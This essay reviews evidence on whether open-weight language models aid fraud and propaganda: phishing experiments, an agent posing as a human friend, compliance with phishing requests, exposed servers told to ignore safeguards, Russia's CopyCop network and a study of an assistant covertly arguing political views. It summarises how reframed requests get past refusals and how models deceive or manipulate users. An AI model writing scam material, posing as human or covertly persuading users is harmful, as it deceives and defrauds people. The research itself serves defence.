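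For the emails, the simulation assumes that the attacker already controls the company accounts that send them. Breaking into those accounts may well be harder than writing the emails. In both cases, the calculation shows that a lack of compute would not stop the campaign, but it does not show whether the campaign would work.

### When frontier performance reaches consumer hardware

If small models keep improving, the assumption about 30B models will become safer with time. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models that run on a single gaming card lag six to twelve months behind leading models. Its data include scores from LMArena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Google's Gemma 3 27B, which runs on such a card, scored 1,363 in March 2025, slightly above the 1,343 of GPT-4o's first version, released ten months earlier. These votes are a closer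 measure of persuasion than science questions are, although people can prefer an answer without changing their minds.

Ahmad Osman made a more cautious forecast in a conference talk described by AI Engineer (2026). He predicted that a single RTX 5090, the card in Epoch AI's analysis, would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027, roughly 18 months after the forecast. He called this prediction conservative. GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity, so the forecast implies a total lag of about two years. Epoch AI's reliance on benchmarks may explain part of the difference.

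Neither estimate covers persuasion, and it is unclear when a gaming graphics card will be able to run a model as persuasive as the closed models that beat the debaters in 2026.

### Training compute as a guide to persuasion

Training compute is easy to estimate for many open models, and some laws use it as a warning sign for dangerous abilities in general. It also works fairly well as a warning sign for persuasive ability if everything else is equal. Among the ten open-weight models with identical fine-tuning, persuasion rose with compute.

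Models usually differ in more than compute. Among models with their developers' own post-training, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a gain of only 0.32 points per tenfold increase in compute, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. At that rate, GPT-4o's 51-fold compute advantage over Llama 3.1 8B would add about half a point. The interval is wide because the comparison included few models, but differences in post-training were clearly large enough to hide any effect of size.

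The compute needed to reach a given level of general capability also falls quickly. At Epoch AI's rate of six times a year, a developer could reach the same level after two years with one thirty-sixth of the compute. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests the rate may be ten times as high. Nobody has measured the rate for persuasion, and persuasion may depend less on the abilities that benchmarks test.

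Training compute also leaves out any compute a user adds later. A commenter on the LessWrong post points out that training compute was a good measure of how much compute an ability required until reasoning models arrived, because they can use far more compute on each answer. Reply selection makes training compute a worse measure for persuasion in the same way, since the 8B model's recorded training compute is the same with or without it.

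Qwen1.5-0.5B, which took about a hundredth of the training compute of Llama 3.1 8B, moved opinion by only 1.2 points. For models of that period, a training run that small was a fairly good sign of a weak persuader. Llama 3.1 8B took less than a tenth of the 10²⁵ operations at which the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk, but it was about as persuasive as GPT-4o when used with a good method for choosing among its possible replies.

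## Evidence on fraud and scams

Fraudsters probably have enough computing power to run a small open-weight model, but how much it would help them is harder to determine. Experiments cannot involve real theft, so researchers have counted clicks on harmless links, asked models for scam material, searched the internet for exposed servers and interviewed people who worked in scam compounds.

### Personalised phishing emails

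In phishing, someone poses as a trustworthy sender to get the recipient to click a link, reveal a password or send money. Spear phishing tailors the message to the recipient, for example by mentioning their research project. Tailoring messages by hand takes time, so criminals could not do it for thousands of people.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested whether AI could automate spear phishing. They recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, for what they described as a study of targeted marketing, and randomly divided them into four groups. Ordinary spam got 12% of recipients to click a link, compared with 54% for an email by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI system researched and wrote on its own, and 56% for AI emails that a person could correct before they were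 sent. The system's information about its targets was accurate and useful in 88% of cases. Each automated email cost about four cents. A person took about 34 minutes to do the same research and writing.

With about 25 people per group, the 95% interval around the AI's 54% runs from roughly 35% to 73%. The AI clearly outperformed ordinary spam, but it could have been much better or worse than the experts. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a new one for each recipient.

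A closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote all the AI emails. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), explains that the team also tried the open-weight Llama 3.1 but sent none of its emails, because there were too few participants to compare models and the researchers thought Claude's emails were the best. Claude's safeguards did little to prevent misuse. Most models refused to write a "phishing email" but would write the same text when asked for an ordinary email. A phishing email can differ from a genuine invitation only in the sender's intentions, which the model has no way to detect.

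The best evidence on open-weight models comes from a much larger experiment at a German university, TU Braunschweig. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent test emails to 7,741 employees as part of the university's regular security training. Information about roughly half the employees was available online. For most of these, open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, running on the researchers' own hardware, summarised the information and wrote a personal email. A security researcher wrote personal emails to another 100, spending seven minutes on each. Everyone else received a generic email, either a fake password notice written by a person or a survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

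The table shows the share of delivered emails whose link someone clicked.

| Email | Employees with information online | Employees without |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised by open-weight models | 10.4% | not sent |
| Personalised by a person | 24.2% | not sent |
| Generic, written by GPT-4o | about 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Generic, written by a person | about 4.9% | 4.0% |

Czybik and colleagues report that personalisation by the models almost tripled the click rate. They give the rate as 10.0%, which includes emails that never arrived. But most of the generic emails went to employees without information online, who clicked on generic emails less often than other employees did. The fairer comparison is within the first column, where the researchers randomly assigned people to the different emails. There, the personalised emails got 1.5 to 2.1 times as many clicks as the generic ones. The generic figures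 in that column come from only about 300 people each, so the true ratio could be somewhat higher or lower.

The human-written emails did more than twice as well as the models'. One researcher wrote all 100, and someone with less experience might have done worse. Still, the small open-weight models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, were probably much less effective than a skilled human. The result is consistent with the tie in the earlier study, which used a much larger model and human experts who did not tailor their email to each recipient.

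The models were also poor at using the information they found. Employees with the most information online clicked on 6.3% of the personalised emails, compared with 12% to 13% for the others. Czybik and colleagues found that the models tended to paraphrase long profiles until the emails lost their specific details. People with long profiles may also be more careful, since they clicked slightly less on generic emails, but that difference was not significant. In a small side trial, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the open-weight models, so newer models may have less trouble with this step.

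The personalised emails cost about three cents each, and one data-centre chip produced all of them in about 50 hours. Heiding and colleagues had paid about four cents per email with closed models, so self-hosting saved very little, and its main advantage was secrecy. The self-hosting team had still needed a closed model earlier, because the small models struggled to write well-structured emails until they were fine-tuned on made-up examples from GPT-4o. Someone copying the method would have to get such examples from a closed model or find another source.

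Two features of the experiment affected the click rates in opposite directions. The university had warned its staff to expect test emails in the coming weeks, which probably made them more careful. It had also set its spam filter to let the emails through. A real attacker could not rely on such an exemption, although the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it.

Older people are a more typical target of fraud than university staff. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 of them (11%) clicked. Meta's models got 8 clicks from 91 emails, xAI's Grok got 3 from 83, and Claude got 1 from 22. DeepSeek's 40 emails and GPT's 33 got none. Meta and DeepSeek, which had both released open-weight models, had the highest and joint-lowest click rates. The samples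 are too small to rank the models, since a true click rate of almost 9% would be compatible with DeepSeek's zero out of 40.

None of these experiments measured what happened after the click. Real victims would still have to type in a password or make a payment, and some would become suspicious before then.

### A week with a false friend

In a romance-baiting scam, the criminal spends weeks or months becoming a victim's friend or partner, then steers them towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) studied whether a model could do the befriending. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners they believed were human. One was a university staff member with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was a software agent built on two closed models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the seventh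 day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent succeeded with 46% of the volunteers and the human partners with 18%. Volunteers also rated the agent as significantly more trustworthy and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages.

The percentages correspond to ten people who obeyed the agent and four who obeyed the human. By the usual test for paired results, that difference is significant only if all four were among the ten. The partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, so some volunteers may have preferred one app to the other. The human partners were doing this as part of their regular jobs, whereas real scammers have months of practice and many work under threat of violence.

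The trial gives better evidence that a model can pass as a person for a week. Some volunteers became suspicious, but nearly all of these decided their partner was human. When the agent forgot a volunteer's name, an apology for being forgetful was enough to allay suspicion. The trial did not test whether a model could get strangers to reply, because the volunteers had agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day.

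Nobody has published a comparable trial with an open-weight model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, so with a lag of three to twelve months, the best open-weight models had caught up with it in general ability by early 2026. Those models need a server, and an 8B model on a laptop might be much worse at keeping a personal history consistent over a week of messages.

### Requests that a model should refuse

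A person who wants a phishing email from an open-weight model may not have to modify the model. In *GuardPhish*, Mishra, Varshney and Sahithi (2026) ran eight open-weight models offline and gave each of them 800 phishing requests, split evenly among fake web pages, emails, text messages and phone scripts. Some requests were openly malicious and others came with an innocent-sounding pretext. The researchers counted how often a model produced something a criminal could use.

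Compliance rates ranged from 2.5% for Llama 3.1 8B on web pages to 98.5% for Vicuna 13B, a chatbot from 2023, on phone scripts. Averaged over all four kinds of request, Llama complied 15% of the time, Vicuna 95%, and the other six models between 28% and 86%. Model size explains little of this variation, since Qwen 2.5 7B is slightly smaller than the Llama model but complied 73% of the time. The developers' post-training choices probably matter much more.

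Phone scripts were the easiest material to get, with an average success rate of 67% across the eight models, followed by emails at 61%, text messages at 57% and web pages at 50%. Mishra and colleagues' own results don't support their claim that text messages consistently had the lowest success rates. Web pages were lower on average, and Llama 3.1 8B complied with a third of the requests for text messages, far more than for any other material.

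Llama 3.1 8B matched GPT-4o at political persuasion with the help of a reward model, but it fairly often refused to help with phishing, at least in its original form.

Mishra and colleagues also found that a model can recognise a malicious request and still carry it out. They used five of the eight models to sort a larger set of 70,015 requests into phishing and legitimate ones. Phi-3 14B missed only 0.8% of the phishing requests in that set, but when given such requests as instructions, it produced usable material for 82% to 91.5% of them, depending on the type of request.

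The comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem. For the sorting task, the models had a detailed definition of phishing and an instruction to choose "phishing" if in doubt, but they had neither when writing. A majority vote of the same five models also determined most of the answers counted as correct, which makes each model's error rate look lower than it was. But these flaws could hardly explain a gap of more than 80 percentage points. A developer who checks only whether a model can identify phishing would learn very little about whether the model will write it.

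Mishra and colleagues suggest screening requests with a small separate filter before they reach the model, and their best filter classified 98% of requests correctly. This could help a company that runs an open-weight model for its employees or customers, but a fraudster who runs the model at home would leave the filter out.

Closed models do not always refuse either. In a separate test of six models, Heiding and Lermen found that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were the least likely to write phishing messages aimed at older people. The other four, two closed (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4) and two open-weight (DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick), each complied with at least 70% of the requests of at least one type. The test used only ten requests of each type, and later models may behave differently. But in 2025, a fraudster refused by one closed model could probably have got the email from another,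 so the main advantage of using an open-weight model was avoiding account suspension.

### Exposed servers

Outsiders normally can't see self-hosted models, but some owners leave them open to the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* (January 2026), a joint project of the security companies SentinelOne and Censys, searched for computers running Ollama, a popular program for using open-weight models on one's own hardware. Over 293 days, it found 175,108 in 130 countries. Many appeared only briefly, and about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. The most common models had 8 to 14 billion parameters, and most copies used about 4 bits per weight.

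Some servers also revealed their system prompts, the standing instructions for the model's behavior. According to a Reuters report published by Carrier Management, the researchers could read these for about a quarter of the models and judged that 7.5% of those prompts could enable harm. That is just under 2% of all the models they observed. SentinelLABS identified at least 201 servers with standard instructions to ignore safeguards.

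These numbers don't measure crimes, because the researchers saw how people had set up their models but not how they used them. Someone may tell a model to ignore its safeguards in order to write a violent novel or test a company's security. The harmful category also covered hacking, hate speech and gore, so only part of the 7.5% concerns fraud. The numbers may also leave out some fraud, since phishing emails look like ordinary business correspondence and a model may need no suspicious instructions to write them.

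The survey's scan also misses fraudsters who keep Ollama's default setting, under which it accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. The exposed servers belong to people who wanted remote access or made a mistake, and there is no reason to think they use models the way careful criminals do. The number of self-hosted models used for fraud could be much higher or lower than the survey suggests.

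SentinelLABS points out that anyone who finds an exposed server can send it work for free, while the owner pays for the electricity. A criminal could use an open-weight model this way without buying or renting hardware, and investigators who traced the text would find the server's owner instead of the criminal. SentinelLABS describes this as a risk and does not estimate how often it happens. The number of exposed servers may be growing. NewMaxx (2026) reports that the security company Cyera put the number at roughly 300,000 in May 2026, although it and SentinelLABS may have counted differently.

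### Reported losses

Official figures show how much harm fraud does, but not how much of that fraud involves AI. Heiding and Lermen cite FBI figures showing that more than 147,000 Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, an average of about $33,000 each. Mishra and colleagues cite the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, which recorded 1.13 million phishing attacks from April to June 2025, about 29% more than a year earlier.

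Increases in reported fraud are hard to attribute to language models. The FBI received about 115,000 reports of phishing in 2019 and 300,000 in 2023, but ChatGPT was available for only the last 13 months of that period. Many victims never report a fraud, so the number of reports can change even when the amount of fraud does not. Victims also rarely know whether a person or a program wrote the message, let alone which program.

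Developers of closed models have better information about misuse. OpenAI, for example, has reported disrupting more than forty malicious networks that used its models. No developer can compile a similar count for a self-hosted model. Documented cases will therefore mostly involve closed models even if criminals use both kinds equally, so a lack of documented cases involving open-weight models is weak evidence that such cases are rare.

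### What criminals choose

Interviews avoid part of this problem, because people who worked in a scam can describe the tools they used, regardless of who made them. Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in romance-baiting scams in Southeast Asia. Most were trafficking survivors whom syndicates had forced to write to victims. All 34 people interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily. They used it to polish their writing, translate messages and draft replies. Thirty of them had instructions to reach it through a VPN, which hides a user's location.

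These scammers had not chosen an open-weight model, and their managers had told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. A downloaded Chinese model running on the compound's own computers would not have to send anything to China, though the worry would be sensible for a Chinese company's chatbot. The managers may not have known this, or may not have wanted the trouble of running a model when ChatGPT worked. The researchers recruited interviewees through charities, survivor networks and other contacts, so the sample may not represent scammers in general. The interviews also provide little evidence about which models scammers chose after the much better open-weight models of 2026 appeared.

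Smaller-scale criminals seem to have similar preferences. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, collected 97,895 discussion threads from underground forums between November 2022 and December 2025. They analysed the whole collection by computer and read over 3,000 threads closely. Most of the AI adoption they found involved mainstream products. It mainly affected activities that criminals had already largely automated, such as running social media bots and manipulating search results, as well as some romance scams.

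Until late 2024, sellers regularly advertised chatbots that they claimed were unrestricted and specially trained for crime. Many forum users asked for free access, but Hughes and colleagues found very little discussion of whether the products were useful. An earlier study they describe found that 212 services selling ways around models' safeguards relied on only eight underlying services, so a criminal chatbot can be little more than somebody else's model under a new name.

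Access to closed models is also for sale. A few months after ChatGPT's release, the resale of OpenAI credits, which pay for use of the company's models, became a recognisable topic on the forums. Some buyers may want a discount, and others to avoid having an account in their own name. The thread counts do not measure how many of the credits were stolen. If buyers can cheaply replace a suspended account, suspension is a weaker safeguard, and they gain less from hosting an open-weight model themselves.

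Forum discussions are an imperfect guide to what people use. Hughes and colleagues excluded organised crime groups and governments, and forum users with a good method may prefer not to advertise it. The study tracked mentions of six mainstream products over time, all of them commercial services, and ChatGPT was mentioned most often. Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek were not among the six, so this comparison does not show how popular they were relative to ChatGPT.

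Hughes and colleagues also found encouraging signs that safeguards were limiting some new kinds of harm, although researchers easily got phishing emails out of closed models. Perhaps safeguards work better when a request looks harmful in itself, as a request for malicious code often does. If so, criminals who only need friendly or businesslike text have less reason than hackers to switch to open-weight models.

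### Where persuasion limits a scam

A more persuasive model helps a fraudster most if persuasion is the main limit on the fraud. In romance-baiting scams, persuasion takes up most of the labour. Gressel and colleagues mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar and found that 87% of them worked on finding victims and gaining their trust. The other 13% handled management, technology, money laundering and the final stage, in which the victim hands over large sums.

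The syndicates have been most willing to use AI for the early stages, which are repetitive and follow scripts. Insiders said that senior staff always handled the final stage, because one mistake could waste weeks of work. Gressel and colleagues expect this to continue even if a model takes over the earlier conversations. A model that is good at making friends would then bring senior staff more victims, but they could handle only a limited number at a time.

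The interviewees said cost was the main obstacle to automating more of the work, because forced labour was still cheaper than paying for a closed model. Small open-weight models could change this. By the earlier calculation, a hundred 14-minute conversations on a laptop would use up only about 25 cents' worth of hardware. But a syndicate would also have to build and maintain a system that remembers each victim, sends messages at believable times and recovers from mistakes. That may be harder than paying for the text, and it is unknown whether a small model could hold a victim's trust for months.

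In phishing, persuasion is a smaller part of the work. The criminal has to get past spam filters, persuade someone to click, use a stolen password before anyone notices and turn the access into money. Hughes and colleagues describe administration, customer management and cashing out as important barriers to expanding many kinds of cybercrime, and a better email does not remove them. Czybik and colleagues recommend measures that still work after a click, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and limiting what each account can access. These measures work equally well whether an open-weight model, a closed model or a person wrote the email.

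Self-hosting would still let a scammer avoid the developer's monitoring, though that monitoring may currently miss many romance scams anyway. Gressel and colleagues tested three moderation tools from OpenAI, Google and Meta on 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations, and none correctly flagged any of them. Meta's tool flagged 98% of simulated tax scams, which contain obvious threats and demands, whereas a typical message early in a romance scam might only ask how someone slept.

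The developer of a closed model could check an account's overall activity as well as its individual messages. An account that keeps up fifty affectionate conversations under different names is suspicious even if each message looks harmless on its own. If developers became good at spotting such accounts, scammers who now use ChatGPT would have a strong reason to switch to open-weight models, including models of the size that already wrote effective phishing emails in Braunschweig.

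## Evidence on propaganda

A propagandist usually needs to change what a large public thinks, whereas a fraudster can make money by fooling a few people out of thousands. An influence operation, which is a covert, organised attempt to change public opinion, needs material, a way to spread it and an attentive audience. Open-weight models can supply the material cheaply, but how much this helps depends on whether propagandists were short of it before.

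### The CopyCop network

The best-documented case is a Russian network of fake news websites that some researchers call CopyCop and others Storm-1516. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), a report by the American security company Recorded Future, counts over 300 sites that the network had created that year by September. Most posed as news outlets for readers in France, Germany or the United States. Others posed as political parties or as a fictional fact-checking organisation with pages in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. The network mainly tries to weaken support for Ukraine and deepen political divisions in the countries that back it.

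The total somewhat overstates the network's size, because about a quarter of the French addresses that Recorded Future lists are mirrors, or copies of other CopyCop sites. Mirrors probably help the network survive when a host takes the original down.

Recorded Future judged it very likely that John Mark Dougan runs the sites, with support from a Moscow think tank, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, and from Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU. Dougan is a former Florida sheriff's deputy who has lived in Russia since 2016.

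### Signs of a self-hosted model

Some CopyCop articles still contained remarks that a language model had addressed to its user. One from February 2025 included an offer to rewrite a text and gave January 2023 as the model's knowledge cut-off, the date its training data ends. Another, from June, ended with a note that "the tone is objective and factual". These remarks show that a language model wrote the articles, but a closed model could have produced them too.

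The evidence for self-hosting comes from the network's computers and from Dougan. In March 2025, a web address linked to him showed the login page of a program for chatting with self-hosted models. In an interview with French media, he showed a script that called software for running models locally. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, he complained that no good models existed for amplifying Russian news. He mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama and said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune models on.

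Dougan is not a reliable source. Recorded Future (2024) had earlier noted that he publicly claimed to own several of the sites while denying that they belonged to a Russian operation. Later that year he denied being behind any such sites. But the login page is evidence independent of his statements, and it is consistent with what he said about his models.

Recorded Future rates it "very likely" that CopyCop hosts its own models, but rates its identification of two altered 8B Llama models only as "likely". The lower rating is reasonable, because the analysts looked for a model that matched Dougan's description and had a similar cut-off date, then picked its two most popular altered versions. The cut-off date a model gives is often wrong, and someone with a powerful server could run a larger model. The evidence that CopyCop uses an altered open-weight model is therefore stronger (good) than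 the evidence that the model is small (only fair).

### Money from military intelligence

CopyCop used Western AI systems before it ran its own models. A Washington Post investigation from October 2024, republished by the Sun Journal, drew on more than 150 Russian documents obtained by a European intelligence service. By mid-2023, Dougan was using AI to fill a site called DC Weekly with translated Russian articles and give them an anti-NATO tone. In the spring of 2024, his sites began to have trouble accessing Western AI systems. He asked for money to build a server that could generate its own content, and a new server was running by the summer. According to the documents, some of a GRU officer's payments to him came after the access problems began.

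Dougan is a rare documented case of a propagandist who began running a model himself after losing access to other companies' systems. The loss seems to have delayed him by a few months at most. Clint Watts of Microsoft told the Post that producing more in-house also made Dougan harder to detect. An open-weight model therefore helped him in a way that a closed one could not, although another operator might have regained access to a closed model.

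Dougan denied any connection with the GRU and suggested that someone had fabricated the documents, but Recorded Future cites the US Treasury as a second source for the GRU's funding of the servers. According to Faktenfackel's *CORRECTIV* (2026), the European Union sanctioned Dougan on 15 December 2025 on the grounds that he received Russian support and instructions for influencing elections. Germany summoned the Russian ambassador the same month. The sanctions and the summons support the claim of state backing, but they are not evidence about which model the network used.

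In November 2026, hackers published data from Dougan's devices. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“* (Hock, 2026) reports that a man whom earlier media reports had identified as a GRU officer regularly sent proof of payment for the fake websites in 2022 and 2023. These payments predate the AI server, so they support the general claim of GRU funding better than the specific claim about the server. *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* (Bernhard, 2026) adds that the leak includes a simulation of a program Dougan developed to mass-publish articles with AI.

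An anonymous source gave CORRECTIV, the German newsroom where both journalists work, early access to the leak and said it was incomplete. The journalists checked samples, and one person confirmed sending Dougan an email that appears in the leak. These checks are decent evidence that the data are genuine, but they cannot rule out that someone altered parts of them.

*Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026), an investigation of the same messages, concludes that Dougan received virtually no money for the work and was broke and largely forgotten by 2026. The network was still active that year. It tried to stir up opinion before two German state elections, and DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) describes another campaign in September.

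### Filler and the stories that spread

Most of what CopyCop's websites publish is real news that a language model has rewritten, often with a pro-Russian slant. This filler makes a new site look like a working newspaper. Occasionally, a site also publishes an invented story, which friendly influencers share on social media.

The stories that spread widely required more than a text model. In October 2023, DC Weekly claimed that the wife of Ukraine's president had spent $1.1 million at a Cartier shop in New York. The article relied on a video of a supposed former shop employee, who turned out to be a student and beauty salon manager from St Petersburg. Another early story claimed that President Zelensky had bought two yachts with American aid, and several senior Republicans cited it as a reason to stop funding Ukraine. A fake video about the vice-presidential candidate Tim Walz, probably also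 made by the network, got nearly 5 million views on X within a day. Some of these fakes used AI-generated faces or voices, but somebody still had to invent an accusation that people would want to share.

The AI-written filler articles attracted much less interest. When Recorded Future examined 35 of the American sites, only six had carried the network's own stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 republished news that apparently nobody shared. Recorded Future (2024) had already judged that the filler was unlikely to affect elections as much as the targeted stories.

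The network's audience figures also suggest that the new server had little effect on its reach. NewsGuard, a company that tracks online disinformation, told the Post that the server greatly increased the network's output, and that its total views since September 2023 rose from 37.7 million in May 2024 to 64 million in October. That is roughly 4.7 million views a month before May and 5.3 million after, a small increase given that an American presidential election was approaching. The figures are rough, and they don't show how many people saw the content or believed it.

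Recorded Future nevertheless considers CopyCop's impact significant compared with that of other Russian operations. It uses the Breakout Scale, which ranks operations from one to six by how far their stories travel beyond the accounts that started them. CopyCop regularly reaches levels three and four, where stories spread across several platforms or into mainstream media. It has also reached level five, where celebrities or politicians repeat them. The scale does not measure whether the stories changed anyone's opinion.

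Removing the models' refusals may even have made the operation clumsier. Recorded Future explains that this can make a model worse at following instructions, and leftover text on the sites suggests that the operators struggled to get output in the format their software needed. Nobody has compared the error rate with that of an unaltered model, so carelessness could explain the errors as well as the alteration does. Having a person read each article before publication would have caught the errors, but it would also have used up much of the labour that the models saved.

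The filler may also influence chatbots. Dougan has said that he wants to do this by filling the internet with Russian versions of events, which chatbots may find in web searches or learn in training. A chatbot can mistake the same claim on many CopyCop sites for confirmation from independent sources, so the filler could be useful even if people don't read it. Recorded Future describes this as a risk but does not measure how often chatbots repeat the network's claims.

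### A propaganda factory on consumer hardware

CopyCop's models mostly rewrote other people's articles. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) tested whether models on consumer hardware could handle the harder task of arguing with strangers while staying in an assigned political character.

Olejnik used four models that run locally. Three were open-weight models with 24 to 30 billion parameters, and the fourth was Gemini Nano, a small model that Google supplies with its Chrome browser. He defined eight characters by their politics, style and tone, such as a far-right character who is aggressive and sarcastic. Each model played each character in 180 discussion threads from ChangeMyView. In one condition it replied to the original post, and in the other to the comment that had changed the original poster's mind. The models wrote 11,520 replies in total.

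Another locally run copy of Qwen3-30B, one of the open-weight models, scored every reply. It rated style, tone and political stance from 1 to 5, and the average of the three was the reply's "persona fidelity". The models averaged between 4.1 and 4.4 when the scoring model saw only the reply and the character description. The character affected the results more than the choice of model. None of the 11,520 replies counted as a refusal, even though nobody had altered the models to prevent refusals.

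Having an opponent made the characters more partisan. A second score combined how well a reply matched the character's ideology, how strongly it expressed it, and whether it contained typical phrases:

ideology score = 0.6 × match + 0.3 × intensity + 0.1 × typical phrases

The score can range from 0.9 to 4.6. The models averaged 3.4 to 3.7 when replying to the original post and 3.9 to 4.1 when replying to the winning comment. Among the far-left and far-right characters, the share of replies that counted as extreme rose from 42–64% to 69–85%, depending on the model.

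The experiment shows that cheap, local models can write in character and rarely refuse. Olejnik did not set out to measure whether their replies would persuade anyone, and a more extreme reply might well persuade fewer people. No human checked the scores, although the judge was not biased towards its own model family, since the Qwen model got the lowest fidelity scores. The models also often failed to follow a much simpler instruction, to write replies of about 300 characters. Even in the better condition, only 20% to 59% of replies were within a fifth of that length.

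Olejnik concludes that individuals can now run fully automated influence operations. His experiment supports this for writing and checking text. An operation also has to create accounts, keep platforms from deleting them and attract readers, none of which he tested. He suggests that investigators could look for accounts whose character is unnaturally consistent from one topic to the next. This is plausible, but a propagandist could instruct the models to be less consistent.

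### Eight weeks of covert argument

Most persuasion experiments pay people to discuss a political issue with a chatbot. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead tested a chatbot that argues covertly while people use it for their own purposes. They built an assistant with web search, voice and other common features, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Users could choose between Claude Sonnet 5, a closed model, and DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight one.

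Participants used an assistant as they normally would for four weeks, and the researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, the first group's assistant argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the topic could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant. At the end, one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

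The covert campaign moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the open conversation moved it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9). On a more precise measure that combined three questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, and the open conversation's effect was 0.36.

One reason is that many people never encountered the argument. Five weeks in, the assistant had mentioned basic income to only about a third of the covert group. Velez and colleagues then added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 40% of the group had never seen basic income mentioned. They had chosen basic income because it fits easily into conversations about jobs and money. Such topics came up in 4.5% of conversations on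 their platform, compared with 0.04% for abortion.

Low exposure does not explain the whole difference. After adjusting for participants who never saw the argument, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Participants whose earlier conversations offered more openings received more than twice as many covert arguments, but they were no more persuaded. The covert arguments were probably too brief to persuade. The assistant wrote a median of 54 words about basic income when it raised the subject covertly, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

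Timing accounts for some of the remaining gap. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas a covert argument could be weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had an opening for such an argument in the last 24 hours, the adjusted effect was 0.14, about two fifths of the open conversation's effect. These people were not a random sample, so the comparison is only suggestive. If the open conversation's effect faded as fast as GPT-4o's did in the British experiments, the 21 points would shrink to about 8 within a month, still well above 1.

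Participants who received the covert arguments were also slightly more likely to think that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Arguing more often or more forcefully might have persuaded more people, but it would also have been easier to notice.

The study is most relevant to a company that controls a popular chatbot. CopyCop has no such chatbot, and its readers see news stories rather than an assistant's asides. The experiment was easier than real propaganda in that the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, whereas a real operator would first have to get people to use the chatbot. But a determined operator could also push harder than the researchers, who told the assistant to be restrained and did not train the models to persuade.

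Velez and colleagues ran a separate survey experiment to check that both models could persuade people about basic income. They randomly assigned participants to talk to one of the two models, a rare direct comparison of an open-weight model with a closed one. DeepSeek V3.2 shifted opinion by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.82. The difference is borderline statistically significant, so Claude was probably more persuasive but may not have been. DeepSeek was persuasive enough that a lack of persuasive ability was very unlikely to be the main problem in the covert campaign.

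### What it costs to reach a listener

If attention is scarce, a propagandist has to buy or earn it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimated both how persuasive chatbots are and how much it costs to get people to talk to one. In two survey experiments with over 10,000 people, conversations with Claude models were about as persuasive as videos by human advocates, including real campaign advertisements.

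The study ran two advertisements on Meta's platforms, one that invited people to chat and one that offered them a dollar to do so. It also calculated the price of recruiting people through Prolific. To get the cost of changing one person's mind, it divided the cost per conversation by 0.05, because a conversation in its first experiment still had an effect of about 5 percentage points a month later.

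| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Cost per persuaded person |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, unpaid advertisement | $3.68 | $74 |
| Chatbot, advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |
| Campaign video on YouTube | $0.05 | $100 |

The chatbot looks cheaper because Chen and colleagues assumed that it would be just as effective in real life as in a survey, but that a video would be only 1% as effective. The 1% was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked. With the median estimate, 14%, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded person, far less than any of the chatbots. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, since the people they recruited on Prolific engaged with it more than those who came through Meta.

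The table also shows that an open-weight model would save little money. Running the closed model cost about 5 cents per conversation, and nearly all the rest was spent on finding people for it to talk to. Even free self-hosting would reduce the $74 by only about a dollar.

Chen and colleagues conclude that ordinary campaigning is much easier to expand. Prolific had only about 110,000 active American users, enough for an estimated 5,500 changed minds. Their projection for Meta supports this conclusion less clearly. Showing the chatbot advertisement to 130 million adults would lead to about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 changed minds, compared with 21,000 from showing the video to 42 million people. The two methods are almost equally effective per person shown an advertisement. But a university placed the chatbot advertisement, and fewer people might respond to an unknown sponsor.

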